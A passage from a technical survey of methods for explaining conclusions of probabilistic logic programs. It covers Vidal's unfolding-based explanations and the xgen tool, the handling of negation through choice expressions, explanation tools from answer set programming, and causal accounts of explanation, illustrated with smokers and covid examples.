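smokes(carl)
    influences(bob,carl)
    smokes(bob)
        stress(bob)
```

Apart from the probabilities, this contains the same information as the program above, so the choice between them is mainly one of notation.

### From the query to the facts

The method is based on *unfolding*, a standard transformation that replaces a condition in a rule with whatever would establish it. For example, given "p if q" and "q if r", unfolding produces "p if r".

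Ordinary unfolding rewrites an existing program. Vidal instead starts from a program with a single rule, which makes the query depend on the statement to explain. The method adds other rules and facts only when a condition requires them, so nothing irrelevant to the proof can enter the explanation. If two rules match the same condition, the method copies the unfinished explanation and continues with one rule in each copy. When it finds a variable's value, it substitutes that value throughout the explanation, since all the lines belong to the same proof.

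The user can mark each *predicate*, meaning a property or relation such as "smokes", as visible or hidden. Unfolding a hidden predicate makes it disappear, leaving only its conditions. A visible predicate stays where it is and gets a rule of its own. With "smokes" visible, the derivation for Carl goes as follows:

1. The starting rule is `query(smokes(carl)) :- smokes(carl)`.
2. Two rules could establish that Carl smokes. One requires Carl to be stressed, which no fact supports, so the method discards that attempt. The other adds the line `smokes(carl) :- influences(Y,carl), smokes(Y)`.
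3. The only fact that matches influences(Y,carl) is influences(bob,carl). The method copies it into the explanation with its probability, 0.3, and replaces Y with Bob.
4. Both rules could establish that Bob smokes, so the explanation splits into two copies.
5. In one copy, Bob smokes because he is stressed. The fact about Bob's stress, with probability 0.8, completes the proof.
6. In the other copy, Bob smokes because a smoker influences him. The only candidate is Ann, with probability 0.1. She smokes because she is stressed, with probability 0.8, and this completes the second proof.

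Step 5 gives the program at the start of this section. Step 6 gives a second one, with probability 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.024:

```
0.1::influences(ann,bob).
0.3::influences(bob,carl).
0.8::stress(ann).
smokes(bob) :- influences(ann,bob), smokes0(ann).
smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), smokes(bob).
smokes0(ann) :- stress(ann).
query(smokes(carl)).
```

In plain English, the two explanations are:

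- Carl smokes because Bob influences him (probability 0.3) and Bob smokes, and Bob smokes because he is stressed (0.8).
- Carl smokes because Bob influences him (0.3) and Bob smokes. Bob smokes because Ann influences him (0.1) and Ann smokes, and Ann smokes because she is stressed (0.8).

"Because" follows Vidal's wording, but it is too strong for a prediction. Nobody has seen Carl smoking, and he probably doesn't, so "Carl would smoke if" is more accurate.

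The name `smokes0` comes from Vidal's method, which renames conditions so that an explanation contains only the proof it is meant to show. Suppose a rule needs the condition q twice, q follows from either a or b, and the proof uses a the first time and b the second. If the explanation called both occurrences q, either rule for q could be used each time, and the program would contain four proofs instead of one. The method therefore names them q1 and q2. Carl's explanation doesn't need the renaming, because only one line concerns Ann's smoking, and a reader may well wonder how `smokes0` differs from `smokes`.

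### Choosing what to show

The explanations now differ between the original smokers program and the variant in which Bob's stress leads Carl to smoke directly. When "smokes" is visible, the variant's first explanation contains the rule `smokes(carl) :- influences(bob,carl), stress(bob)` but no line in which Bob smokes.

If the user hides "smokes", however, the difference disappears. Both programs then produce the same rule next to the same two facts:

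```
query(smokes(carl)) :- influences(bob,carl), stress(bob).
```

This is the old list of facts, written as a rule. Vidal acknowledges that explanations with nothing visible are not very different from partial worlds. But Vidal's software hides everything by default, so a user who marks nothing as visible gets little more than the list the method was meant to improve on.

When a proof uses only facts that are certain, hiding predicates can remove the explanation. Suppose p(X) follows from r(X,Y), r(X,Y) follows from s(Y), and s(b) is a plain fact. If everything is hidden, the explanation of p(a) is just that p(a) is true. Making r visible gives the more useful explanation that p(a) is true because r(a,b) is true.

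At the other extreme, with every predicate visible, the explanation includes every rule the proof uses, which could take hundreds of lines for a long proof. The user has to choose between these extremes before seeing the proof, when it is hard to know which intermediate conclusions matter. Vidal's 2024 paper suggests avoiding this problem with an interface that initially shows only the conclusion and lets the reader click on a statement to see the reasons for it.

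### How unfolding can change the probability

Unfolding does not change what follows from the rules of an ordinary logic program, but in a probabilistic program it can turn one random choice into two, which changes the answer. Vidal gives two examples of this.

The first involves a duplicated fact:

```
q(a).
q(a).
0.8::p(X) :- q(X).
```

The rule gives p(a) a single chance of 0.8, however many times the program establishes q(a). Unfolding q(X) produces one copy of the rule for each way of establishing it, and so the line `0.8::p(a)` appears twice. ProbLog treats repeated probabilistic facts as separate coin tosses. The statement p(a) is now true if either toss succeeds, and its probability rises from 0.8 to

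$$1-0.2^2=0.96.$$

This could easily happen by accident. Vidal's version of the smokers program generates the stress facts with the rule `0.8::stress(X) :- person(X)`. If the list of people included Bob twice, naive unfolding would raise the probability that he is stressed from 0.8 to 0.96, and the probability that Carl smokes from 0.2448 to about 0.289.

In the second example, two proofs share a fact:

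```
0.6::a.
0.7::b.
0.8::c.
p :- a, b.
p :- b, c.
```

Here p requires b together with a or c, so its probability is 0.7 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.644. It is tempting to simplify the first rule by folding the probability of b into it, which gives `0.7::p :- a`. But the second rule still uses the original b, so there are now two independent tosses where there was one. The proofs have probabilities 0.42 and 0.56, as before, but they no longer succeed and fail together as often, and the probability of p becomes

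$$1-(1-0.42)(1-0.56)=0.7448.$$

This error appears only when one combines the explanations, because each has the correct probability on its own.

To prevent the second error, Vidal's method always treats probabilistic facts as visible. It copies each fact into the explanation as its own line and leaves the condition in the rule. It also keeps the fact's original name, so two explanations that use b refer to the same b. So influences(bob,carl) appears as a separate line in both of Carl's explanations. Folding it into the rule for one of them would have made the combined probability 0.258.

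The first error is harder to rule out. A condition in a probabilistic rule is safe to unfold only if it doesn't have several proofs with the same result. Vidal notes that a system could check this as it runs, but for simplicity the paper excludes programs in which the same probabilistic fact occurs more than once. The software accepts such programs but relies on the user to mark the risky predicates as "unsafe". It then doesn't unfold those predicates in probabilistic rules, so the rule's probability applies only once.

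### What the two theorems guarantee

Vidal proves two results about *successful* explanations, meaning those in which every condition has led to a fact. The first is that they correspond to proofs. A query has a proof in the original program if and only if there is a successful explanation in which the query has exactly one proof, with the same answer and the same probabilistic facts. It follows that the explanation keeps the probability of the proof. If $D$ is the proof, $F(D)$ the set of probabilistic facts it uses, and $E$ the explanation, then

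$$P_E(q)=P(D)=\prod_{f\in F(D)}p_f.$$

Because $F(D)$ is a set, a fact that the proof uses twice counts once. A fact with probability 0.4 contributes 0.4 and not 0.16.

The second theorem concerns all the explanations together. If $E_1,\dots,E_n$ are all the successful explanations of $q$ in a program $\mathcal{P}$, then

$$P_{\mathcal{P}}(q)=P_{E_1\cup\dots\cup E_n}(q).$$

The union is a single program that contains every line of every explanation exactly once. For Carl it gives the correct probability, 0.2448, whereas adding the two explanations' probabilities ignores their overlap. Pasting Carl's two explanations into one file would give 0.416 instead, because the file would list Bob's influence twice and ProbLog would treat it as two chances to influence Carl.

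The theorems help check that the transformation is correct, but they don't give the user one object that is both short and complete. A single explanation is short but has the probability of one proof, while the union has the probability of the query but can be as hard to read as the original program. Without the query line, Carl's union has eight lines, two more than the original program. In a program about a thousand people, the union would at least leave out everyone irrelevant to Carl.

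### When the user sees only some explanations

Neither theorem limits how much probability is missing when a user sees only the first few explanations. The union of those explanations gives only a lower bound on the conclusion's probability, and an upper bound requires some information about the proofs left out.

Kimmig and colleagues get this information from unfinished proofs. Completing a proof can only add conditions, so its final probability cannot exceed the product of the probabilities of the facts used so far. Suppose the search for Carl's second explanation stops after finding that Ann might influence Bob. The unfinished proof has probability at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. After correcting for overlap with the first proof, Carl's probability must be between 0.24 and 0.246. Vidal's method also builds unfinished explanations of this kind before reaching a successful one, so a tool could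 use them to tell the user how much probability might be missing.

On large programs the bounds may stay far apart. *Lazy Explanation-Based Approximation for Probabilistic Logic Programming* describes a search that brings in a rule only when the best explanation found so far depends on it. The paper reports a test on 500 queries about a biological network, with 15 minutes for each query. The final bounds were within 0.01 of each other for 89 queries and at least 0.25 apart for 139. For those 139, even a user who saw every explanation found would have only a rough idea of the probability. Without the lazy step, the search produced no useful bounds for any of the 500 queries.

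A missing explanation also matters more once the user starts changing the probabilities, which a runnable explanation makes easy. An explanation that is nearly complete for the current answer may be a poor guide to what would change it. For example, Carl's first explanation accounts for 98% of his probability of smoking. If the user halves the probability of Bob's stress to 0.4, the explanation returns 0.12, while the full program returns 0.1344. If the user sets that probability to zero, the explanation returns zero, although Carl could still start smoking through Ann's influence on Bob.

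### The xgen tool

Vidal implemented the method in xgen, a tool of about a thousand lines of Prolog. It takes a ProbLog program and a query, then prints each explanation with its probability, followed by the combined program. It also saves the explanations as files that ProbLog can run. The input may contain probabilistic facts and rules, with or without variables. The user marks visible and unsafe predicates in comments.

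One of the examples that come with xgen adds asthma to the smokers example. Each person is stressed with probability 0.3 and influences any given other person with probability 0.2. Anyone who smokes has asthma with probability 0.4. Stress still makes people smoke, but influence now works only between friends, so X smokes if X has a friend who smokes and influences X.

John and Rose are friends, and so are Rose and Anna. The query is whether John has asthma, and xgen finds three explanations:

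| Why John might have asthma | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| He smokes because he is stressed | 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.12 |
| He smokes because Rose is stressed and influences him | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.024 |
| He smokes because Anna is stressed and influences Rose, who influences him | 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.0048 |

The original program and the combined explanations both give a probability of 0.139152. The example marks "smokes" as unsafe. John's smoking has three proofs, and without the mark, unfolding would give each proof its own 0.4 chance of leading to asthma, raising the combined probability to about 0.145.

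The example does not mark any predicate as visible, so the second explanation contains the line `smokes(john) :- influences(rose,john), stress(rose)`. This line omits Rose's smoking and her friendship with John, both of which the original rule requires. A reader could easily conclude that living with a stressed person is enough to make John smoke.

Since John and Rose are friends with each other, John smokes if Rose smokes and Rose smokes if John smokes, so a search that doesn't check for repetition could run forever. To avoid this, xgen does not unfold a condition that repeats one it is already trying to establish. For some programs, this also excludes valid proofs. Vidal can guarantee that xgen finds every proof only for certain classes of program, such as those whose recursive rules refer to themselves just once. For other programs, the combined program may miss some proofs and give too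 low a probability, despite the second theorem.

The number of explanations is a more basic problem, since there is one for every proof. Cabalar and Muñiz (2024), in *Model Explanation via Support Graphs*, show how quickly it can grow even in a program with no probabilities or negation. In their example, each hill in a row has a captain and two riflemen. Both riflemen fire when their captain signals, and the next captain signals on hearing a shot from either of them. Each hill therefore doubles the number of explanations for the signal, so there are $2^n$ after $n$ hills, and more than a million after 20. Ranking them by probability wouldn't help, because nothing in the example is uncertain and they would all have probability 1. A person would explain the whole chain in one sentence, by saying that at every hill the riflemen fire and the next captain hears them. Cabalar and Muñiz suggest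 treating explanations as solutions to a search problem, so that the user can ask for one, several or all of them, or state a preference for some kinds over others. This makes the output manageable, but each explanation still covers only one of the many routes.

Vidal's method also excludes *function symbols*, which let a program keep building new objects from old ones, for example to number an unlimited series of dice. The language also has no annotated disjunctions and does not support evidence, so xgen cannot explain why Bob is probably stressed given that Carl smokes.

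The method also lacks negation, which is hard to add for derived conclusions. Negating a probabilistic fact is easy, since "Bob is not stressed" is just the other outcome of the same coin toss. But "Bob does not smoke" is true only when every possible proof that he smokes fails, so a method that follows one proof at a time has no single chain of inference to offer as an explanation.

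## Explaining conclusions that depend on something being false

Explaining why Carl doesn't smoke requires ruling out both proofs that he does, one from Bob's stress and one through Ann.

De Raedt and Kimmig point out that an explanation of a negated statement has to break every explanation of the positive one, by flipping the truth value of at least one fact in each. If Bob doesn't influence Carl, both proofs fail at once. If he does, Bob must be free of stress, and either Ann doesn't influence him or she is free of stress too. "Carl does not smoke" therefore has three minimal sufficient sets of choices:

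- *not* influences(bob,carl), with probability 0.7
- *not* stress(bob) and *not* influences(ann,bob), with probability 0.18
- *not* stress(bob) and *not* stress(ann), with probability 0.04

A user who sees only one of these sets has to know both proofs to understand why it is enough.

The number of such sets can grow much faster than the number of proofs. The player loses the game of lights if one light is off in each of the two winning pairs, and there are 2 × 2 = 4 ways to choose those lights. With ten pairs, the game would have ten ways to win and 1,024 minimal ways to lose.

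The probability of a negated statement is still easy to compute once the probability of the positive statement is known. Carl smokes with probability 0.2448, so he doesn't smoke with probability 0.7552. When a rule contains "not", the PITA algorithm in *Well-Definedness and Efficient Inference for Probabilistic Logic Programming under the Distribution Semantics* negates the decision diagram for the positive statement. The negated diagram represents a covering set for the negated statement, but people can't tell the reasons by reading it.

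### Negating a set of choices

Vidal's 2024 paper tackles this problem for programs with negation and annotated disjunctions. Its main example extends the covid rule with masks, vaccination and age. In the notation used so far, the program is:

```
0.9::covid(X) :- pcr(X).
0.4::covid(X); 0.3::flu(X) :- contact(X,Y), covid(Y), not protected(X).
0.3::ffp2(X); 0.4::surgical(X); 0.1::cloth(X) :- person(X).
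0.8::vaccinated(X) :- person(X).
0.6::vulnerable(X) :- not young(X).
0.2::young(X); 0.5::adult(X) :- person(X).
```

protected(X) :- ffp2(X).
protected(X) :- vaccinated(X), not vulnerable(X).

person(p1).  person(p2).  person(p3).
contact(p1,p2).  pcr(p1).  pcr(p2).
```

Someone who tests positive on a PCR test has covid with probability 0.9. A contact can pass on covid only to someone who is not protected. An FFP2 mask, a tight-fitting filter mask, always protects its wearer. Vaccination protects only people who are not vulnerable. Anyone who isn't young is vulnerable with probability 0.6.

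Vidal uses *atomic choice* to mean one outcome of one rule for particular people, such as "p1 wears a surgical mask". A *composite choice* is a set of atomic choices that don't conflict, so it cannot give p1 two kinds of mask.

Take the statement that p1 is vulnerable. It requires the 0.6 chance to come up and p1 not to be young. The age rule has two outcomes other than "young", namely "adult" and neither of the two, so the statement has two composite choices:

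- the chance comes up, and p1 is an adult
- the chance comes up, and p1 is neither young nor an adult

To make the statement false, one has to contradict both. One can contradict a composite choice by replacing any of its atomic choices with a different outcome of the same rule. A *hitting set* contains one such replacement for each composite choice. In the table, the rows are the ways to contradict the adult case, and the columns are the ways to contradict the case where p1 is neither young nor an adult:

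| | Chance fails | Young | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance fails** | chance fails | redundant | redundant |
| **Young** | redundant | young | impossible |
| **Neither** | redundant | impossible | impossible |

The impossible combinations give p1 two ages. The redundant ones include "chance fails", which is already enough without an age. Two explanations remain: p1 is not vulnerable if the chance fails or if p1 is young. In general, for a set $K$ of composite choices,

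$$\mathrm{duals}(K)=\mathrm{mins}\big(\mathrm{hits}(\overline{K})\big),$$

where $\overline{K}$ lists the replacements available for each composite choice, "hits" forms every hitting set, and "mins" discards the impossible and redundant ones. The duals hold in exactly the worlds where no member of $K$ does.

The same procedure gives much longer results for "p1 is not protected". p1 can go without an FFP2 mask in three ways, by wearing a surgical mask, a cloth mask or no mask. p1 must also be unvaccinated, or be vulnerable at one of the two ages that allow it. This makes 3 × (1 + 2) = 9 composite choices. A search that opened a branch for each would have nine copies of whatever remained to be proved, and 81 if the query also required p2 to be unprotected. Vidal gives these numbers as twelve and 144, but the paper's definition gives nine and 81, and a later example in the paper also has nine.

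### An algebra of choices

Vidal avoids the copies by attaching a *choice expression* to each branch. This is a formula built from atomic choices with "and", "or" and "not", plus symbols for "always" and "never". "Not ffp2(p1)" can then stand for all three of the other mask outcomes at once, and the nine composite choices shrink to two alternatives:

$$(\neg\text{ffp2}\wedge\neg\text{vaccinated})\;\vee\;(\neg\text{ffp2}\wedge\text{vulnerable}\wedge\neg\text{young})$$

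The search needs only one branch, even if p2 must also be unprotected. In that case, the branch's expression has four alternatives instead of 81.

Two choice expressions count as equal if they hold in the same worlds. Vidal proves that choice expressions form a Boolean algebra under this definition, so one can simplify them with the usual laws of logic, such as De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (a or b)" into "not a and not b". Mutually exclusive outcomes allow further simplifications. For example, "a surgical mask and a cloth mask" becomes "never", and "a surgical mask and not an FFP2 mask" becomes "a surgical mask".

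How much negation shortens an explanation depends on the program. In the smokers program, every fact has only two outcomes, so "Bob is not stressed" stands for a single choice and negation doesn't shorten the explanation. The expression for "Carl does not smoke" still has three alternatives, although they now share a branch.

Vidal's method also rewrites each expression as a list of alternatives joined by "or". For the game with ten pairs of lights, that list would have 1,024 entries. The algebra would allow a much shorter formula with one part per pair, meaning "in every pair, at least one light is off". An explanation tool should probably keep the shorter formula.

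### The covid example in full

The search procedure is called *SLPDNF-resolution*. It extends SLDNF-resolution, the standard way of searching for proofs in logic programs with negation as failure. Each step has a list of conditions still to prove and a choice expression for the worlds where the proof so far works. The procedure deals with one condition at a time:

- For a condition that follows from an ordinary rule, it substitutes the rule's own conditions and leaves the expression alone.
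- For a condition that follows from a probabilistic rule, it does the same and also adds the required outcome to the expression.
- For a negated condition, it builds a separate tree with all the proofs of the positive statement. It joins their expressions with "or", negates the result and adds that to the current expression. If the combination is impossible, the branch fails.

For the query covid(p1), two rules apply. The test rule needs a positive test, which p1 has, so this proof succeeds with probability 0.9.

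The contact rule applies with probability 0.4, provided that p1 is unprotected and has a contact with covid. The only contact is p2, who has covid with probability 0.9 given a positive test. To handle "not protected(p1)", the procedure builds a tree for "protected(p1)". This requires a tree for "vulnerable(p1)", which in turn requires one for "young(p1)". The procedure then works back from the innermost tree to get the expression with two alternatives shown above.

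These alternatives overlap, since an unvaccinated person may also be vulnerable and not young. To avoid counting such cases twice, one counts the second alternative only for people who are vaccinated:

$$P(\neg\text{protected})=0.7\times(0.2+0.8\times0.6\times0.8)=0.4088$$

The contact proof therefore has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.4088 = 0.147168. Without the condition about protection it would have been 0.36.

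The two proofs overlap as well, and here the overlap is impossible to miss, because 0.9 and 0.147168 add up to more than 1. The contact proof changes the answer only when the test proof fails, so

$$P(\text{covid(p1)})=0.9+0.1\times0.147168=0.9147168.$$

Vidal leaves calculating these probabilities to existing systems. A simple translation produces a program that contains only the random choices, from which ProbLog or PITA can compute the probability of any choice expression. The user would see 0.147168 next to the contact proof, although contact with p2 adds less than 0.015 to the probability that p1 has covid.

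Vidal presents each proof as a tree. For the contact proof, it looks like this:

```
covid(p1)                                  [0.147168]
    contact(p1,p2)
    covid(p2)
        pcr(p2)
    not protected(p1)
        not ffp2(p1) and not vaccinated(p1)
        or
        not ffp2(p1) and vulnerable(p1) and not young(p1)
```

To turn the tree into English, the programmer adds a sentence template for each predicate as a comment in the program. For example, `%!read covid(A) as: "A has covid-19"` supplies the wording for the top line. With templates for the other predicates, the explanation becomes roughly:

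- p1 has covid-19 because p1 had contact with p2, p2 has covid-19, and p1 was not protected.
- p2 has covid-19 because p2's PCR test was positive.
- p1 was not protected because p1 didn't wear an FFP2 mask and was not vaccinated, or because p1 didn't wear an FFP2 mask, is vulnerable and is not young.

This is far easier to read than a possible world or a decision diagram. The part about p2 also gives a chain of inference, though not a causal one, since a test doesn't cause the disease.

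The part about protection is weaker because, below "not protected", the tree lists random choices instead of rules, which is the kind of explanation Vidal criticises elsewhere in the paper. The reader never learns that vaccination fails to protect vulnerable people, and so may wonder why vulnerability matters. The same problem would arise with Carl, because the original smokers program and the variant in which Bob's stress leads Carl to smoke directly have the same choice expression for "Carl does not smoke". Below a "not", their explanations would again be identical.

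The names of random choices can also mislead. Vidal names each choice after the conclusion of its rule, so "vulnerable(p1)" in a choice expression means only that the 0.6 chance came up. A young person is not vulnerable even if it does. This is harmless in the covid tree, because "not young" appears next to "vulnerable(p1)".

Vidal's naming causes a problem in an explanation of why p1 is *not* vulnerable. The correct expression is "the chance fails or p1 is young", which the naming turns into "p1 is not vulnerable or p1 is young". The paper then recommends deleting any repetition of the statement being explained, which leaves "p1 is not vulnerable because p1 is young". This explanation accounts for a probability of 0.2, but the probability that p1 is not vulnerable is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. Giving the chance its own name would solve the problem.

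### What the theorem covers

Vidal proves that the procedure finds the right worlds. Let $s$ be a complete setting of all the random choices, $\omega_s$ the world it produces, and $\mathrm{expl}(Q)$ the set of composite choices that the procedure finds for a query $Q$ without variables. Then

$$Q \text{ is true in } \omega_s \iff \text{some } \kappa\in\mathrm{expl}(Q) \text{ satisfies } \kappa\subseteq s.$$

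This equivalence gives soundness from right to left, because every composite choice found guarantees the query, and completeness from left to right, because the composite choices cover every world where the query is true. They therefore form a covering set. The proof works outwards from the innermost negation, because a negated condition is evaluated correctly only if the search has found every proof of the positive statement.

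The definition in the accepted manuscript mistakenly makes a negated condition fail when the positive statement has no proof. "Carl is not stressed" would then fail in every world of the smokers program, although it is true in all of them. Such a condition should succeed without adding any choice, as the theorem requires.

The theorem holds only for programs without function symbols, so the number of random choices is finite. Every world must also have exactly one model, which rules out pairs of rules such as "p if not q" and "q if not p".

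The search must also end, so it must not get stuck in loops like the one between John and Rose in the asthma example. Vidal suggests adapting SLG-resolution, a search method that stores intermediate results and handles such loops.

The procedure does not accept evidence, so it cannot explain a probability that depends on an observation. Vidal leaves adding evidence and building a tool to future work. The paper reports no implementation, and nobody has yet tested these explanations on users.

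### How answer set programming deals with "not"

Researchers in answer set programming have studied explanations of negation for longer, but their problem is usually easier. Their user typically has one answer set and asks why a statement is true or false in it, which is like explaining a single possible world.

Suppose Bob influences Carl, but Bob isn't stressed and Ann doesn't influence him. Explaining why Carl doesn't smoke in this world requires only a failed condition for each rule that could have made him smoke. Carl isn't stressed, and Bob doesn't smoke because he is neither stressed nor influenced by Ann. Hitting sets aren't needed because the facts are already settled. Vidal's task is harder because Carl doesn't smoke in 11 different worlds, and the reasons vary between them.

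Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur (2026), in *An XAI View on Explainable ASP*, survey fifteen methods for explaining answer set programs. The ones that explain individual statements differ considerably in how they treat negation:

| Method or tool | Does it explain why a statement is false? | What happens to a negated condition |
|---|---|---|
| Off-line justifications | Yes | Traced to failed conditions, or marked as assumed |
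| Causal justifications | Depends on the version | Taken for granted in the original version |
| Support graphs, used by xclingo | No | Left out |
| s(CASP) trees | Yes | Given a proof of its own |
| xASP2 | Yes | Traced to failed conditions, with as few assumptions as possible |

*Off-line justifications* are graphs in which every statement has a plus or a minus sign. As Fandinno and Schulz (2018) explain in *Answering the "why" in Answer Set Programming*, a false statement points to whatever blocked the rules that could have established it. This may be a false statement that a rule needed to be true, or a true statement that a rule needed to be false.

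*Causal justifications* combine joint causes and alternative causes in algebraic expressions. Accounts of how they handle negation differ because the method has changed. *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (Arias, Carro and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2014 version, which treats negated conditions as assumptions that need no reason. Eiter and colleagues refer to a 2017 version and list it as explaining false statements too.

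Cabalar and Muñiz deliberately leave negation out of their support graphs. In their example, a light is on if someone has flipped the switch and nothing is abnormal. A blown fuse, a broken bulb, or a blackout without a generator would be abnormal. Their explanation for the light being on is just that someone flipped the switch. A fuller explanation would also have to mention that there is no blown fuse, no broken bulb and no blackout, and rule out every other way a bulb might break, though none has happened. For the light, most people would probably agree that the shorter explanation is better.

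For medical advice, the missing conditions matter more. Arias and colleagues tested s(CASP), a system that searches backwards from a query, on a program that encodes about 80 pages of rules for treating chronic heart failure. Its explanation for recommending ACE inhibitors, a type of heart drug, lists the stage of the disease and a measurement of heart function. It also states that there is no evidence that the drug would be dangerous, since the patient has no history of angioedema (a kind of swelling) and is neither pregnant nor planning a pregnancy. The explanation from xclingo includes the stage and the measurement but doesn't mention the missing conditions, which a doctor would want to check.

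s(CASP) was also much faster on that query, taking 0.35 seconds while xclingo took nearly two minutes. The program has 1,024 answer sets because treatments unrelated to the question may or may not be chosen. xclingo had to process every answer set, while s(CASP) needed only what was relevant to the question.

To prove a negated statement, s(CASP) automatically writes *dual rules* that say when the statement is false. In another of the paper's examples, laser eye surgery is suitable for patients who are short-sighted, are not short of money and don't already have corrective lenses as an option. The dual rules for "not laser surgery" cover three cases:

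- The patient is not short-sighted.
- The patient is short-sighted and short of money.
- The patient is short-sighted, is not short of money and has corrective lenses as an option.

The extra conditions make the cases exclusive, which avoids redundant explanations but can leave an explanation incomplete. The example patient is short of money and could also have corrective lenses, but the explanation mentions only the money.

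The last tool in the table, xASP2, works on a given answer set and can explain why something did not happen. Alviano, Trieu and colleagues (2023) show this in *Explanations for Answer Set Programming* with a planning puzzle about stacking blocks. A user who asks why the agent can't put block *a* on the table straight away learns that the agent isn't holding it yet. They also tried the tool on a commercial program with 420 rules and 651 facts, which had two answer sets where its developers expected one. xASP2 took about 15 seconds to explain an unexpected statement, and the explanation involved only 30 of the rules, 11 of the facts and one assumption.

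Assumptions become necessary when rules depend on each other through negation. In an example by Eiter and colleagues, the owner sells every old donkey that isn't a musician, and every donkey that the owner doesn't sell becomes a musician. In one answer set, the donkey is sold. xclingo explains this with the facts that it is a donkey and that it is old. xASP2 adds the assumption that it is not a musician. s(CASP) also explains why it is not a musician, but does so by assuming that the donkey is sold, which makes the explanation circular. Vidal's method excludes such programs, so its explanations never need such assumptions.

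### What could carry over to probabilities

Leaving out negated conditions, as support graphs do, would be a mistake in a probabilistic program. In the light-switch example, the reader only misses some background. In the covid example, the contact proof would still show a probability of 0.147168, but the probabilities of the steps shown would multiply to 0.36, and the reader could not tell where the difference came from.

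Dual rules look more promising, because they would restore the chain of inference that Vidal's trees lose below a "not". The explanation could say that p1's vaccination gave no protection because p1 is vulnerable, instead of merely listing vulnerability as a choice. Exclusive cases would also give probabilities that add up. "Carl does not smoke" would have these three:

- Bob doesn't influence Carl (0.7).
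- Bob influences Carl, but Bob isn't stressed and Ann doesn't influence him (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054).
- Bob influences Carl and Ann influences Bob, but neither Ann nor Bob is stressed (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0012).

The total is correct, at 0.7552, but this list has the same weakness as ProbLog's exclusive proofs. It makes it look as if Ann has to influence Bob for her lack of stress to matter, when that condition only prevents double counting.

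s(CASP) could also help to expose gaps in a program. All three cases above rely on Carl himself not being stressed. Vidal's choice expression never mentions this, because the program contains no random choice about it. If the modeller simply forgot to include Carl's stress, the explanation gives no hint of the omission. A tree in the style of s(CASP) would include a line saying that there is no evidence that Carl is stressed, and a reader who knows Carl might object. The standard wording "there is no evidence that" is useful here, as it separates facts that are missing from the program from facts such as Bob's stress, which the program includes and which happen to be false in some worlds. Arias and colleagues also let programmers write a separate template for the negated form of a statement, so a probabilistic tool could word the two cases differently.

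Another option is to pick one world and explain the negated statement there, as off-line justifications do for an answer set. In the most probable world where Carl doesn't smoke, Bob smokes but does not influence him. That one reason accounts for 0.7 of the 0.7552, or about 93%, and many users would be content with it. xASP2 would be a poor choice here because it takes as given any statement already false in the *well-founded model*, the part of the solution that follows without guessing. In the smokers program, nothing requires a guess once the facts are settled, so xASP2 would report that Carl doesn't smoke without giving a reason.

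## Explanation as cause: what would have happened otherwise

Someone who asks why there is a storm wants to know what caused it. When a barometer falls, a storm is probably on its way, and a program with a rule to that effect can derive a storm from the barometer reading. The methods described so far would build their explanation from that derivation, even though the barometer did not cause the storm and holding its needle still would not prevent it.

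In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Urszula Chajewska and Joseph Halpern treat all explanations as causal. They are responding to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, for whom X explains E if learning X would raise the probability of E for someone who did not yet know E. By that definition, a symptom explains the disease that causes it, and so does "the patient has the disease and a coin landed heads", which raises the probability of the disease to 1. Requiring an explanation to come causally before what it explains rules out both.

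Chajewska and Halpern also separate explaining an observation from explaining a belief. If someone believes that it rained last night, wet grass is a good explanation of the belief, because noticing wet grass causes people to believe it rained. If someone sees rain falling and asks why, wet grass does not explain it. Similarly, a proof that uses a rule to infer a disease from a symptom explains why the program gives the disease its probability, but not why the patient fell ill.

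In their definition, an explanation consists of a piece of causal mechanism and some conditions that precede the event in that mechanism. A speaker can leave out whatever the listener already knows. Suppose Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A friend who knows that he worked with asbestos needs to hear that 70% of asbestos workers develop the disease, while someone who already knows that risk needs to hear that he worked with asbestos.

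To compare explanations, Chajewska and Halpern use two numbers. One is the prior probability of the explanation, and the other is its *explanatory power*,

$$EP(X,E)=\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(E)},$$

where both probabilities leave out the observation of E. Multiplying the two numbers gives $P(X\mid E)$, which is what the search for a most probable explanation maximises. The product can hide a conflict between them. Imagine a bag of 100 coins, 99 of which land heads nine times out of ten, while one lands tails nine times out of ten. Somebody draws a coin, tosses it and gets tails. The coin is still one of the 99 with probability 0.92, but drawing one of those made tails *less* likely, so it is an odd thing to offer as the reason. The rare coin has an explanatory power of 8.3 and a prior of only 0.01. Chajewska and Halpern rank one explanation above another only if it does at least as well on both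 numbers, and here they leave the choice to the user.

Applied to Carl's smoking, the ranking gives sensible results:

| Candidate | Prior | P(Carl smokes), given the candidate | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob influences Carl | 0.3 | 0.816 | 3.33 |
| Bob smokes | 0.816 | 0.3 | 1.23 |
| Bob is stressed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.23 |
| Ann is stressed | 0.8 | 0.246 | 1.005 |

"Bob smokes" ranks above "Bob is stressed", which ranks above "Ann is stressed". Bob's influence on Carl has by far the most power but a low prior, so the ranking doesn't place it above or below the others. The most probable world, by contrast, listed Ann's stress and Bob's as though they were equal.

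### Two programs with one distribution

All this assumes that one can tell which way causation runs. The probabilities alone do not always show it. Here is a program with one fact and one rule:

```
0.5::a.
b :- a.
```

And here is the same program with the letters exchanged:

```
0.5::b.
a :- b.
```

In both programs, a and b are true together with probability 0.5 and false together with probability 0.5. The programs therefore give the same answer to every query, with or without evidence, and no amount of data on a and b could favour one program over the other.

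Now let a mean that a pump is running and b that its warning light is on. If b follows from a, the light is on because the pump is running, and if a follows from b, the pump is running because the light is on. The inference is equally valid in both cases, and a tool that prints "because" before each condition will present these opposite explanations as equally certain.

The two programs give different predictions under intervention. An *intervention* on a statement deletes every rule or fact that could establish it and then sets it to the chosen value. Unscrewing the bulb, for example, makes b false. The pump then still runs with probability 0.5 if the pump controls the light, but stops if the light controls the pump. *Seeing* that the light is off implies that the pump is off in either program, so observing and intervening give different answers in the program where the pump controls the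 light.

### Reading rules as causal laws

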